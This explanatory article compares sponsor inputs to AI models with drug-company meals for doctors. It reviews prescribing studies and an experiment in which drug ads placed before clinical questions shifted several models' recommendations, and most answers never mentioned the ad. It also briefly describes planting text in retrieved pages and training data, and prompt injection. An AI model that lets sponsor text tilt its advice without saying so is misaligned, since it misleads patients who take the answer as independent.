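# How small sponsor inputs in prompts, retrieved documents or training data can bias AI recommendations

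## What are sponsor inputs, and why compare them with gifts to doctors?

A sponsor input is any text or data that a party with a commercial interest in an answer places where it can affect an AI model's output. For example, suppose a doctor offers a patient with high blood pressure two drugs that suit the patient equally well and cost the same. The patient asks a chatbot which one to take. Before answering, the chatbot's software fetches a few web pages about the drugs, including one written by the maker of one drug. Everything on that page is true, but it describes the company's drug at length and mentions the rival only in passing. If the chatbot now recommends the company's drug more often than it would have without the page, the page has biased the recommendation, because the patient had no medical reason to prefer either drug.

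People already ask chatbots questions like this. *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on eye medicine, gives the example of a patient who asks for the best treatment for multiple sclerosis. A search engine gives the patient several sources to compare, while a chatbot gives a single answer, which may lead the patient to ask a doctor for a particular brand. The commentary does not measure how often this happens.

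The same worry about doctors is older. Studies find that doctors who accept gifts from a drug company, even a single meal, tend to prescribe more of that company's drug. In both settings, a small commercial input comes before advice that the patient assumes is independent. How far the comparison holds depends on how a language model produces an answer.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

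A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Because the pick is random, the same question can get different answers.

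Two things determine the probabilities. One is the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the function. Developers set them during training, by adjusting them over and over so that the model predicts a huge body of text more accurately, and then so that its answers score better with human or automated raters. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The other is the context, meaning everything the model reads when it answers: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results that the software has added. ("Reads" is shorthand. The text goes into the calculation.)

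The model receives its context as one long sequence. Markers separate the operator's instructions from the patient's question, and training makes the model respond differently to each part, but a sentence from a drug company's page still enters the same calculation as the question. A sponsor who wants a different answer therefore has to change the context or the weights.

### Four routes for a sponsor's words

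| Route | Who controls it | How long the effect can last | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement in the context | The advertiser writes it; an app, tool or ad network places it | One answer, or the rest of the conversation | Whoever runs the software; the user only if the answer passes it on |
| System prompt | The operator of the chatbot | Every conversation until the operator edits it | The operator, and usually not the user |
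| Retrieved documents | The sponsor writes the page; a search system picks it | Every answer for which the search returns the page | Anyone who opens the page, though its author may be unclear |
| Training data | The sponsor can publish text; the developer chooses what to train on | Every answer until someone retrains or replaces the model | Almost nobody |

The system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator gives the model before the user's first message. The operator can be a different company from the one that built the model. For example, a pharmacy chain could rent a model, put its own name on the chatbot and add a line to the system prompt asking it to mention one manufacturer's products where suitable. That line would come before every customer's question.

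In retrieval, the system fetches documents from the web or a database before the model answers. A sponsor has less control here, because a page has no effect unless the search system selects it, but can compensate by publishing many pages. Crossman and colleagues describe how a well-funded person or company could flood the internet with articles and reviews, so that a chatbot's summary reflects what looks like widespread endorsement.

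A page that a chatbot retrieves today may also be in the training data a developer collects for next year's model, and deleting the page afterwards does not remove its influence from the model's weights. Sponsor material can enter more directly through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. If the pharmacy chain fine-tunes its chatbot on old customer-service replies, some of which staff copied from a manufacturer's leaflets, text from the leaflets becomes training data without anyone intending it.

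Sponsor inputs need not involve payment. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, distinguish between paid advertising, a platform favouring its own products, and outsiders planting text without the platform's cooperation. The effect on the answer can look the same in each case, but they suggest disclosure for paid advertising, antitrust enforcement for self-favouring and better security against planted text.

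### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

A doctor who accepts lunch from a drug company may feel some obligation to return the favour. The doctor may also learn something true about the drug, or just remember its name more easily the next time a patient needs a prescription. These explanations are hard to distinguish using prescribing records.

Unlike doctors, language models don't receive gifts such as free lunches. Any bias a sponsor causes in a model has to come from the model following instructions, from it treating the sponsor's text as evidence, or from training that changed its weights.

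Developers train models to follow operators' instructions, so a model that favours a brand because an operator told it to in the system prompt is doing roughly what it was trained to do. This looks more like an employee obeying an employer than a doctor influenced by a free meal. A web page may also contain a command to the chatbot, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

A system that weighs text as evidence is more like the doctor who learns something, and this is not always a fault. If a manufacturer's page reports a sound trial in which its drug prevented more strokes, a good adviser should shift towards that drug. Qiu and Mei accept that people short of time may benefit when a system brings up relevant products. It becomes a problem when the text shifts the recommendation further than its content justifies, which is why the example has two equally suitable drugs.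 A page that only repeats a brand name might also make that name more likely to appear in the answer, much as the doctor recalls a name more easily.

When sponsor inputs in training data change a model's weights, the change is the closest thing the model has to a habit. It can bias the model's answer to a patient even when the context contains no sponsor text, so inspecting the context would not reveal the influence.

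A prompt that describes a gift might lead a model to produce something that looks like gratitude, because models learn from human writing, which is full of returned favours. The cause would still be text in the context acting through trained weights, and a researcher could test the gift wording like any other.

Sponsor inputs and gifts to doctors also differ in how long they last and how many people they affect. Meals add up in one doctor's memory and affect that doctor's patients. An advertisement in a chatbot's context usually disappears when the conversation ends, while a change to the system prompt or the weights reaches everyone who uses that version of the product. There is also no common measure for a $20 meal and a web page, so we can only compare whether a small input is associated with a measurable shift, and whether a larger input is associated with a larger one.

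### Dose, baseline and odds ratio

"Dose" here means the measured amount of sponsor input. For doctors, it may be the value or number of gifts. For a model, it may be the number of documents in the context or the share of the training data. Doses in different units can't be compared directly.

Suppose a researcher asks the chatbot about the two blood-pressure drugs 100 times with no sponsor page in the context, and it recommends the company's drug 40 times, giving a baseline of 40%. The researcher then asks another 100 times with one sponsor page added and everything else the same, which makes this a paired test. A third set of 100 runs has two sponsor pages.

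| Sponsor pages (the dose) | Runs recommending the drug | Change from baseline | Odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 of 100 | – | 40 to 60, or 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 50 of 100 | 10 percentage points | 50 to 50, or 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 60 of 100 | 20 percentage points | 60 to 40, or 1.5 | 2.25 |

The second column, read as a percentage, is the sponsored recommendation rate. The odds are the number of runs that recommend the drug divided by the number that do not, and the odds ratio is the odds at a given dose divided by the odds at baseline. In these invented results, the rate rises with each added page, which is a dose-response relation.

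In the example, an odds ratio of 1.5 means that recommendations rose by a quarter, from 40 to 50, rather than by half. From a baseline of 2%, the same odds ratio would raise the rate by only about one percentage point, to about 3%. An odds ratio from a study of doctors therefore cannot be compared with a change in percentage points from a test of a model unless the baselines are known.

If the sponsor page had no effect, chance would still produce a gap of 10 points or more about one time in six with 100 runs on each side, but almost never with 1,000.

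Qiu and Mei put the same idea in general form. They define commercial influence as

$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

where $x$ is the promoted product, $u$ stands for the user's preferences, $c$ for the situation, $\pi$ for the sponsor's intervention and $\varnothing$ for no intervention. The "do" marks something that a person has deliberately set, as opposed to something an observer happened to notice. Here models are much easier to study than doctors. A researcher can run a model with and without the sponsor page, but nobody can send a doctor back to last Tuesday without the lunch, and a company may well choose to feed doctors who already liked its drug.

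A recommendation rate misses some kinds of influence. Qiu and Mei list four kinds of influence: which product the answer mentions, how it frames the choice, what the user does next, and what the user comes to prefer in the long run. A chatbot could sway a patient without changing the rate if it still named both drugs equally often but always began with the rival drug's side effects.

### Advertising in chatbots at the end of 2026

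Google put advertisements into AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) records that they had reached eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults on the free and low-priced Go tiers, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By late August, the ads were bringing in revenue at an annualised rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 21, the ads were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

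How often a user sees an ad depends heavily on the subject. In June, Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reviewed more than 400,000 responses for the marketing firm Evertune and found ads in about 13% of them. Two months later, SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* put the rate for commercial questions at one in four, based on 50,000 prompts in 20 categories. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports that Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search, showed ads about as often. In September, Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, reported ads in nearly half of chats about video games. Games had the lowest rate of Robinson's twelve categories in June, at 6.7% of responses. Counting by chat instead of by response explains some of that gap,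 and rapid growth probably explains some too. Evertune and SE Ranking both sell marketing tools, so they have an interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to get the counts wrong.

The healthcare figures matter most for the patient with two drugs. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, against 2.64% in AI Mode. OpenAI had said in February that ads could not appear near health topics, so either its practice has changed or it and SE Ranking define health topics differently.

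Most of these ads are not sponsor inputs to the model. ChatGPT shows them in a labelled box below the finished answer. In Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*, OpenAI executive Assad Awan says the model has no information that an ad is present unless the user asks about it. Adblock Plus' *Ads in AI Report 2026* (2026) notes that the ad matches the user's prompt and not the answer, so the answer sometimes recommends a competitor of the advertised brand. In the first academic audit of these ads, Emma Lurie and colleagues collected 3,602 of them through 91 simulated accounts and found them clearly separate from the response text, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. These findings support OpenAI's account but don't prove it, because they don't compare the same answers with and without the ad.

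An ad beside an AI's answer can influence the user, as a poster in a waiting room can influence a patient. It can bias the AI's recommendation only if it enters the model's context, and newer products bring ads closer to doing so. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad starts a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser.

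AI agents that search and shop for people already receive ads in the text they read. Many agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for doing so, and the software adds whatever the tool returns to the model's context. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) contacted 101,363 open MCP servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). The count is a lower bound because another 159,724 servers required logins. On the 226 servers whose results contained ads, only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labelled as sponsored. The ads changed when the query signalled an intention to buy, but each tool's labelling stayed the same. Any label reaches the model as ordinary text, and the model may leave it out of its answer. The study examined only the servers' responses, so it did not measure how often this happens.

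## What do small industry payments do to doctors' prescribing?

Doctors who accept meals from a drug company prescribe more of its drug, partly because companies market more to doctors who already prescribe a lot. Studies that follow the same doctors over time still find that the meals increase prescribing, usually by a few per cent.

Nearly all the recent evidence comes from matching two US government databases doctor by doctor. Since August 2013, companies have had to report what they give to doctors, and these reports are available in a public database called Open Payments. It covers cash and gifts in kind worth about $10 or more, and most of the entries are lunches. Medicare Part D, the public drug insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, records what each doctor prescribes to the people it insures. The results therefore describe American doctors and mostly older patients.

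### One meal, four drugs

The best-known study is *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016). It covers 279,669 doctors who prescribed from at least one of four drug classes in 2013. The researchers looked at the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each class: rosuvastatin for cholesterol, nebivolol and olmesartan for blood pressure, and desvenlafaxine for depression. They found 63,524 payments connected with these drugs. Of these, 95% were meals, which were worth less than $20 on average.

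Doctors who had received a single meal chose the promoted drug over others in its class more often in all four classes. The comparison adjusted for specialty, practice setting, demographics and how much each doctor prescribed overall.

| Promoted drug | Average share of its class | Odds ratio after one meal | Share that the odds ratio implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
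| Olmesartan | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Nebivolol | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Desvenlafaxine | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

If a drug had 10% of the prescriptions in its class, an odds ratio of 1.70 would raise its share to about 16% (the odds rise from 0.111 to 0.189). The real shares were smaller, so the gains are smaller. The last column roughly estimates each gain using the average share as the baseline, although that average includes some doctors who had meals. By this estimate, nebivolol gains about two prescriptions in every hundred. Desvenlafaxine has by far the largest odds ratio but the smallest gain, at 0.7 percentage points.

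Doctors who had more than one meal, or a meal worth more than $20, favoured the promoted drug even more strongly. Chance is unlikely to explain the association, because the study included so many doctors that the 95% confidence interval for nebivolol runs only from 1.69 to 1.72. Timing is a bigger problem, because the payments date from August to December 2013 but the prescriptions cover the whole year. A doctor who prescribed nebivolol in March and had lunch with its maker in October still adds to the association. DeJong and colleagues say that they found an association and not a cause.

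### Larger payments go with larger differences

*Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) also used data from 2013, and tested whether drug costs rose with the size of payments in 12 specialties. About 47% of the 725,169 doctors studied had received something in the second half of the year, with a median of $138. Within each specialty, the study split the paid doctors into fifths by amount and compared each fifth with doctors who had received nothing. Drug costs per patient rose with payments in all 12 specialties. Costs in the top fifth exceeded those of unpaid doctors by amounts ranging from $27 per patient in general surgery to $2,931 in neurology.

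The share of brand-name drugs mostly rose with payments too, but surgeons who took payments prescribed a lower share of brands than surgeons who didn't. Doctors in the top fifth by payments received over $6,000 on average, so their results provide little evidence about small gifts such as meals. The study combined payments from all companies and costs for all drugs, so it can show that doctors who receive more from industry have higher prescribing costs, but not that they favour the companies that paid them.

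Zezza and Bachhuber (2018), in *Payments from drug companies to physicians are associated with higher volume*, tested the link between payments and prescribing more closely, using opioid painkillers. They matched doctors who received no opioid-related payments in 2013 but some in 2014 and 2015 with doctors who received none in any of the three years. They matched on state, specialty and earlier spending on opioids. They then used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the unpaid group from the change in the paid group. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a new national guideline.

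| Opioid-related payments to the doctor | Extra daily doses a year | Extra spending on opioids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Under $45 | 649 | $902 |
| $45 to $91 | 905 | $2,090 |
| $91 to $327 | 2,317 | $8,796 |
| $327 or more | 7,789 | $52,307 |

The increase in the lowest tier is equivalent to nearly two more patients taking an opioid every day for a year. Spending rises much faster than doses because the doctors who received the largest payments also moved to more expensive opioids. The top tier has no upper limit, so the table can't show whether each additional dollar has more or less effect than the one before.

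*Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten US studies of prescribing for pain. Eight of them report a dose-response pattern, seven for payments and one for hospitals' restrictions on marketing. In one 2020 study of opioids, doctors in the lowest quarter of payments wrote 6.9 more prescriptions a year than unpaid doctors, and those in the highest quarter wrote 41 more. In another study, each additional meal was associated with 0.7% more opioid prescriptions.

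The eight studies draw on the same two databases and overlapping years, so they largely describe the same doctors and provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Gharbia and colleagues rated nine of the ten studies at moderate risk of bias, mainly because paid and unpaid doctors may differ in unrecorded ways. They rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for both how much doctors prescribe and how much it costs.

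A dose-response relation is weaker evidence of causation here than it usually is. If a company buys the most lunches for the doctors who already prescribe its drug most, doctors who receive more lunches will prescribe more of the drug even if the lunches have no effect.

### Companies choose whom to feed

Researchers mostly agree that industry payments are associated with doctors' prescribing, but they disagree about why. Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, cite an earlier review in which all 36 studies found that doctors who received payments prescribed more of the paying company's drugs or prescribed more expensively.

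Drug companies monitor what individual doctors prescribe and send sales representatives to the heavy prescribers. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020) found in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* that doctors who later received a payment for a drug were already prescribing 9% more, measured by cost, than doctors who never received one. How much a doctor already prescribes is therefore a confounder, a third factor that drives both the payment and the later prescriptions.

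Doctors who received small payments for long-acting insulins prescribed much more of them the following year than similar doctors who received none. Inoue, Tsugawa and colleagues (2021), in *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin*, paired 51,295 doctors who had received such payments in 2016 with 51,295 who had not. The doctors in each pair were similar in sex, years in practice, specialty and medical school. Nearly all the payments were meals, with a median value of $15. In 2017, patients filed an average of 134.5 claims for long-acting insulin per paid doctor, compared with 76.8 per unpaid doctor.

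The pairing did not account for how much insulin each doctor had already been prescribing. When Inoue and colleagues compared the change from 2016 to 2017, claims rose by 4.4 for paid doctors and 2.0 for unpaid ones, a difference of only 2.4. In another analysis, which adjusted for each doctor's total diabetes prescriptions in 2016, the gap in 2017 was 3.9 claims. Among doctors who had prescribed no long-acting insulin in 2016, it was 3.6.

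More than nine-tenths of the original gap disappears in each case. Some of that reduction may reflect real influence, since lunches in 2016 or earlier could have raised a doctor's prescribing before the comparison begins. Even so, 58 claims is probably far too high an estimate of the effect of a few lunches. Targeting probably also inflates the study's estimate of 24% more claims for every five meals, which did not adjust for earlier prescribing either.

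### Comparing doctors with themselves

Researchers can avoid this problem by checking whether a doctor's prescribing changes just after a payment. A doctor's fixed traits, such as having many diabetic patients, can't explain a change from one month to the next.

Carey and colleagues did this for 574 drugs, using monthly prescriptions for a 20% sample of Part D patients from 2013 to 2015. Leaving out their controls for payments from competing companies, their model is

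$$y_{pdt} = \sum_{r \neq -1} \beta_r D^{r}_{pdt} + \delta_{pd} + \delta_{dt} + \varepsilon_{pdt}$$

Here $y_{pdt}$ is how much of drug $d$ doctor $p$ prescribes in month $t$. The term $\delta_{pd}$ is that doctor's usual level for that drug, which accounts for heavy prescribers. The term $\delta_{dt}$ captures anything that affects the drug's prescribing by all doctors that month, such as a television campaign, and $\varepsilon_{pdt}$ is random variation. $D^{r}_{pdt}$ equals 1 if month $t$ is $r$ months after the doctor's first payment for the drug and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is negative for months before the payment. Each $\beta_r$ is then the difference in prescribing from the month just before the payment.

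The $\beta_r$ did not climb in the months before the first payment, which suggests that companies weren't picking out doctors whose prescribing was already speeding up. Afterwards, the number of patients on the drug rose by an average of 1.8% over the first year, and spending on it rose by 7.6%. Spending rose more because the effect was concentrated among expensive drugs. By about a year after the payment, prescribing had drifted back to its earlier level.

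Carey and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at payments of $20 or less. Spending rose by $11 a month in the first six months, compared with $12 for payments of all sizes. The increase is not quite the effect of a single payment, because doctors who received one payment averaged 2.8 over the following year.

An effect of this size is still worth paying for. The researchers roughly estimate that 2.8 visits cost a company $596, including the sales representative's time, and bring in $3,051 in extra sales over a year.

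Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, used a similar method to study three new blood thinners, Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto. Paid doctors were already prescribing these drugs at a rising rate before their first payment, so the researchers had to estimate that trend and subtract it. Prescribing still rose faster after the payment, but this result depends more on estimating the trend correctly than Carey and colleagues' result does.

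In one study, each quarter in which a doctor received food raised prescribing of the promoted drug by 5%, and each quarter with a speaking or consulting fee raised it by 6%. The median food payment was $13 and the median fee was over $2,000. A fee added about six times as many patients as a food payment, because the doctors who earned fees already prescribed more, but it cost roughly 150 times as much, so the effect was far from proportional to the money spent.

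The fees also affected prescribing by doctors who received nothing. When a doctor took a fee, each colleague who shared patients with that doctor prescribed about 2% more of the drug. Doctors who earned fees had more than 60 such colleagues on average, so the combined effect on colleagues was larger than the effect on the paid doctor. In the 2022 journal version of the study, Agha and Zeltzer estimate that payments of all kinds raised prescriptions of the promoted blood thinners by 23% over three years, with a quarter of the increase coming through colleagues. Most doctors who receive food receive it repeatedly, so small effects can add up to a large one.

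Studies with other designs have found effects of different sizes. In *The cost of influence*, Newham and Valente (2024) combined causal models with machine learning to study diabetes drugs. They found that payments led doctors to prescribe more brand-name drugs, which raised drug costs by $23 for every dollar the doctors received. At that rate, a $15 lunch would add $345. Their April 2023 working paper put the figure at $30, so the estimate is somewhat sensitive to how they made it. They also found that responses varied widely among doctors, mainly with how much patients had to pay out of pocket.

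A 2018 working paper by Grennan and colleagues on cardiologists and statins found a much larger effect than the other studies. It estimated that payments raise prescribing of the promoted statin by 73%. The paper relied on the fact that some hospitals ban promotional meals, which affects who receives them for reasons that have little to do with an individual doctor's preference among statins. Agha and Zeltzer think their own estimate is smaller because it captures the effect of one more payment, while Grennan and colleagues' method captures the whole accumulated relationship between a company and a doctor. That seems plausible, though doctors at hospitals with bans could also prescribe differently for other reasons.

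The estimates of around 2% to 8% are the better guide to the effect of a single small payment. They adjust for each doctor's usual level of prescribing, and two teams studying different sets of drugs got similar results. The estimates could still be too low, because that usual level includes any preference the doctor formed over years of earlier lunches.

### Do patients get worse treatment?

Prescribing more of a drug isn't necessarily harmful, because the extra patients might need it or might be switching from an equally good one. Mitchell and colleagues therefore studied four situations in cancer care where the drug was a poor choice. Guidelines advised against two of the treatments, and the other two cost more than an alternative without working better.

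The researchers used Medicare records for patients diagnosed between 2014 and 2019. They counted an oncologist as paid if the drug's maker had given them anything for that drug in the year before the patient's diagnosis. The median total payment ranged from $60 to $156.

| Treatment | Patients who got it, unpaid oncologist | Patients who got it, paid oncologist | Difference within the same oncologist, in percentage points (95% interval) |
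|---|---|---|---|
| Denosumab, a bone drug, for prostate cancer that still responds to hormone treatment | 31.4% | 49.5% | 7.4 (2.5 to 12.2) |
| Drugs that boost white blood cells (GCSF), with chemotherapy that rarely calls for them | 26.6% | 32.1% | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) |
| Nab-paclitaxel instead of the cheaper paclitaxel | 7.3% | 15.1% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.5) |
| A branded drug where a generic or near-copy exists | 88.3% | 83.5% | 1.2 (−6.0 to 8.5) |

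The last column compares patients of the same oncologist, some who arrived within a year of a payment and some who did not. As with insulin, much of the raw gap disappears. Almost none remains for the white-cell drugs, and the interval for branded drugs is too wide to conclude much. For denosumab, a gap of 7.4 points remains, which means about one more patient in every 14 received a drug that guidelines advised against.

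Denosumab can cause dangerously low calcium and the death of bone in the jaw. Mitchell and colleagues did not measure whether the extra patients had either side effect, so their study is evidence of worse treatment but only indirect evidence of injury.

Carey and colleagues looked for harm in two other ways and found none. Five major drugs lost their patents during their study, and doctors who had received payments from the brand's maker moved patients to the generic as quickly as other doctors did. They also scored each drug in three classes (statins, antipsychotics and one group of blood-pressure drugs) by its average effect in trials. The average score of the drugs doctors prescribed did not change after a payment, and they could rule out a fall of more than 0.007 standard deviations.

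These findings can both be right. An average score would miss patients who receive an effective drug they don't need, and those are the patients Mitchell and colleagues counted. Agha and Zeltzer's results on blood thinners are consistent with the denosumab result. Food payments raised prescribing by 1.7% both among patients at high risk of bleeding, for whom these drugs are most dangerous, and among patients at lower risk. The payments therefore did not make doctors more selective about who got the drugs. Some of the extra prescriptions may well have helped, though, since only about half of the patients with an irregular heartbeat who should get a blood thinner do.

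### Gratitude, information or a familiar name

A $13 lunch could change a prescription through reciprocity (returning a favour), information or salience (the drug's name comes to mind sooner). Asking doctors doesn't establish which of these is responsible. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* (Fickweiler, Fickweiler and Urbach, 2017) describes a survey of 105 trainee doctors in which 61% said industry gifts did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought the same of other doctors.

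The explanations make different predictions, and the payment studies test some of them. If doctors were repaying a favour, a bigger favour should usually bring a bigger repayment. Yet in Carey and colleagues' data, payments under $20 had nearly as much effect as the full range of payments, and a lunch and a $2,000 fee had similar percentage effects on prescriptions of blood thinners. Even if any gift, however small, creates about the same sense of obligation, that would not explain why colleagues of paid doctors also prescribed more, or why food payments for one new blood thinner slightly raised prescriptions of its competitors, since a grateful doctor has no reason to reward a rival company.

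Fees look different because they reduced prescriptions of competing drugs and because doctors often earned them repeatedly, sometimes receiving tens of thousands of dollars over several years. These doctors have a financial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Information better explains the effects on colleagues' prescribing and on competing drugs. A doctor can learn from seeing what a specialist prescribes, and a talk about a new blood thinner may persuade a doctor that the whole class is worth using. But if lunches mainly taught doctors useful things, prescribing should become more accurate, and in the blood-thinner study it did not. The first lunch should also have the largest effect, because later ones repeat much of the same material, but Agha and Zeltzer found that later payments had effects at least as large as the first. Useful knowledge also shouldn't wear off within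 a year, but the effect in Carey and colleagues' study did.

One-sided information fits the findings better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an oncologist at a sponsored meal may hear, correctly, that regulators approved denosumab for a broad range of solid tumours, but not hear that this kind of drug does nothing for one group of prostate cancer patients. They also point out that the clearest and best-publicised advice in their study was against the white-cell drugs, and payments made no detectable difference to prescribing of those drugs. Clear independent guidance may protect doctors from a sales pitch, although four treatments are too few to establish that.

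Salience is consistent with the effect fading over time, repeated payments mattering, and even cheap lunches having a strong effect. It is also the hardest of the three explanations to disprove, because it makes no firm prediction about how large the effect should be or which patients it should reach. All three could easily operate together, in different proportions for different doctors.

An experiment that varied the food and the sales talk independently would separate their effects. The payment databases can't be used this way because a sales representative usually brings both. Carey and colleagues note that some visits involve no food, and that a busy doctor sometimes accepts the lunch but skips the meeting. Comparing these two groups of doctors would come close to that experiment, but Open Payments leaves out visits without food and does not record whether a doctor who took the lunch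 also heard the talk.

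## Does a drug advertisement in the prompt change which drug a model recommends?

On average, models recommend a drug more often when the prompt contains an advertisement for it. The closest test so far is *Ad-verse Effects*, which Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. The 12 AI models tested chose a given drug in 35% of responses without an advertisement and in 47.6% when an ad for that drug came just before the question, according to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026). The size of the shift depended heavily on which company made the model.

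### How the experiment worked

The researchers gave each model 33 clinical cases written by doctors, with each case presented either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The patient's details and the treatment options were the same in both versions. Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*, adds that in the main experiment the model had to choose one of four drugs and that the ad described the product without asking the model to recommend it.

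The ads contained no request, so the models weren't simply following an instruction. Comparing responses with and without an ad can't show whether the models treated the ad's content as evidence or just became more likely to repeat a name they had seen. A neutral encyclopedia entry about the same drug might have caused some of the same shift in recommendations.

The team analysed 258,559 responses, an average of about 650 for each combination of model and case. Random variation across that many answers can't explain a gap of nearly 13 percentage points. But repeating a question hundreds of times mostly shows how models respond to that question, so 33 cases is still a fairly small sample of the patients and drugs people ask about.

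Shryock reports that grants from the US National Institutes of Health partly supported the work, but Jeannot writes that it had no funding. According to Jeannot, the researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

### Google's models moved most

The three Gemini models chose the advertised drug more than 20 percentage points more often when they saw the ad, according to Jeannot. For OpenAI's models, the increase was 3 to 18 points. Anthropic's three most advanced models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, showed no clear effect, so a model can read an ad and still give nearly the same recommendations as it would without one. The study tested versions available in February 2026, and all three companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

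The advertised drug went from 0% to 100% of responses in four of the 396 combinations of model and case (12 models and 33 cases). Two of these reversals, from different models, involved dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug that also treats heart failure. Complete reversals were rare, and if every combination counts equally, the four together add only about one percentage point to the average shift.

A small change in a model's probabilities can also completely reverse its recommendation. Suppose a model gives one drug a probability of 51% and its rival 49%. If the software always picks the most likely option, the model never recommends the rival. An ad that moves two percentage points to the rival would make the model recommend it every time, so a patient who asks that question would get a different answer because of the ad.

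The ads did not clearly increase recommendations of supplements that lack good evidence or of clearly inferior drugs. Similarly, industry payments made no detectable difference to oncologists' use of white-cell drugs, for which the guidance was clearest. An ad may matter most when the medical evidence does not settle which drug is best.

But a small effect on bad choices would be hard to detect. If a model recommends an inferior drug 1% of the time, an ad that raised the odds by as much as the average ad in the main experiment would bring the rate to only 1.7%. Finding no clear increase therefore doesn't rule out a small one, which could matter in a product used by millions of people.

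### Most answers didn't mention the ad

When the researchers let the models explain their choices in free text, only 29.9% of the responses mentioned the advertisement. Jeannot reports rates from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6, with no change in the models' stated confidence. A patient who saw only the answer would usually have no sign that the prompt had included an ad.

Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, against 19.4% for responses that chose something else. This suggests that the models used the ad as a source of arguments, but the responses could overlap with the ad without copying it, because any response that recommends a drug will list its advantages, and an honest ad lists many of the same ones. A better comparison would be between responses that recommend the drug when the ad is present and those that recommend it when the ad is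 absent.

Opus 4.6 mentioned the ad most often and was one of the models whose recommendations the ads did not clearly change. A model that identifies text as advertising might give it less weight, but one model is not enough evidence to establish this. A model could also mention an ad and still recommend the advertised drug.

### How close this is to ads in real chatbots

Omar and colleagues put the ad into the model's context. OpenAI uses a separate system to select the ads now in ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), so the experiment doesn't show that those ads bias ChatGPT's drug advice.

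Omar and colleagues' set-up is closer to an AI agent that calls a search tool and receives ads mixed in with the results. Pouryousef and colleagues found that such ads rarely carry a label, but every ad in this experiment had one. If models discount text marked as advertising, the experiment could understate the effect of ads in tool results. It could also overstate the effect, because an agent usually reads a lot of other text along with the ad, while each conversation in the experiment contained only one ad, one case and one question. The study didn't test specialised medical chatbots.

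Drug makers have more opportunity to advertise in chatbots than they had at the start of 2026. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI now permits some health ads, after changing its rules four times since March. That probably explains at least some of the ads that SE Ranking found on healthcare prompts.

### Is one ad like one meal?

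A rise from 35% to 47.6% is an odds ratio of about 1.69:

$$\frac{0.476 / 0.524}{0.35 / 0.65} \approx \frac{0.908}{0.538} \approx 1.69$$

This falls within the range of 1.18 to 2.18 that DeJong and colleagues found for doctors who received a single meal, and almost exactly matches their figure of 1.70 for nebivolol. The match is mostly a coincidence, because the two studies measured different things.

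| | Doctors and one meal | Models and one ad |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 1.18 to 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Starting share | 0.6% to 8.8% | 35% |
| Gain in percentage points | About 0.7 to 2.2 | 12.6 |
| Outcome | Share of a year's prescriptions in a drug class | One choice from four drugs |
| Timing | A meal at some point in the last five months of that year | An ad just before the answer |
| Who decided on the exposure | The drug company and the doctor | The researchers |

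The most important difference is in the last row. Omar and colleagues decided which prompts contained an ad, so the ad caused the difference they measured. Drug companies chose which doctors to buy meals for, and that probably inflates the doctors' odds ratio.

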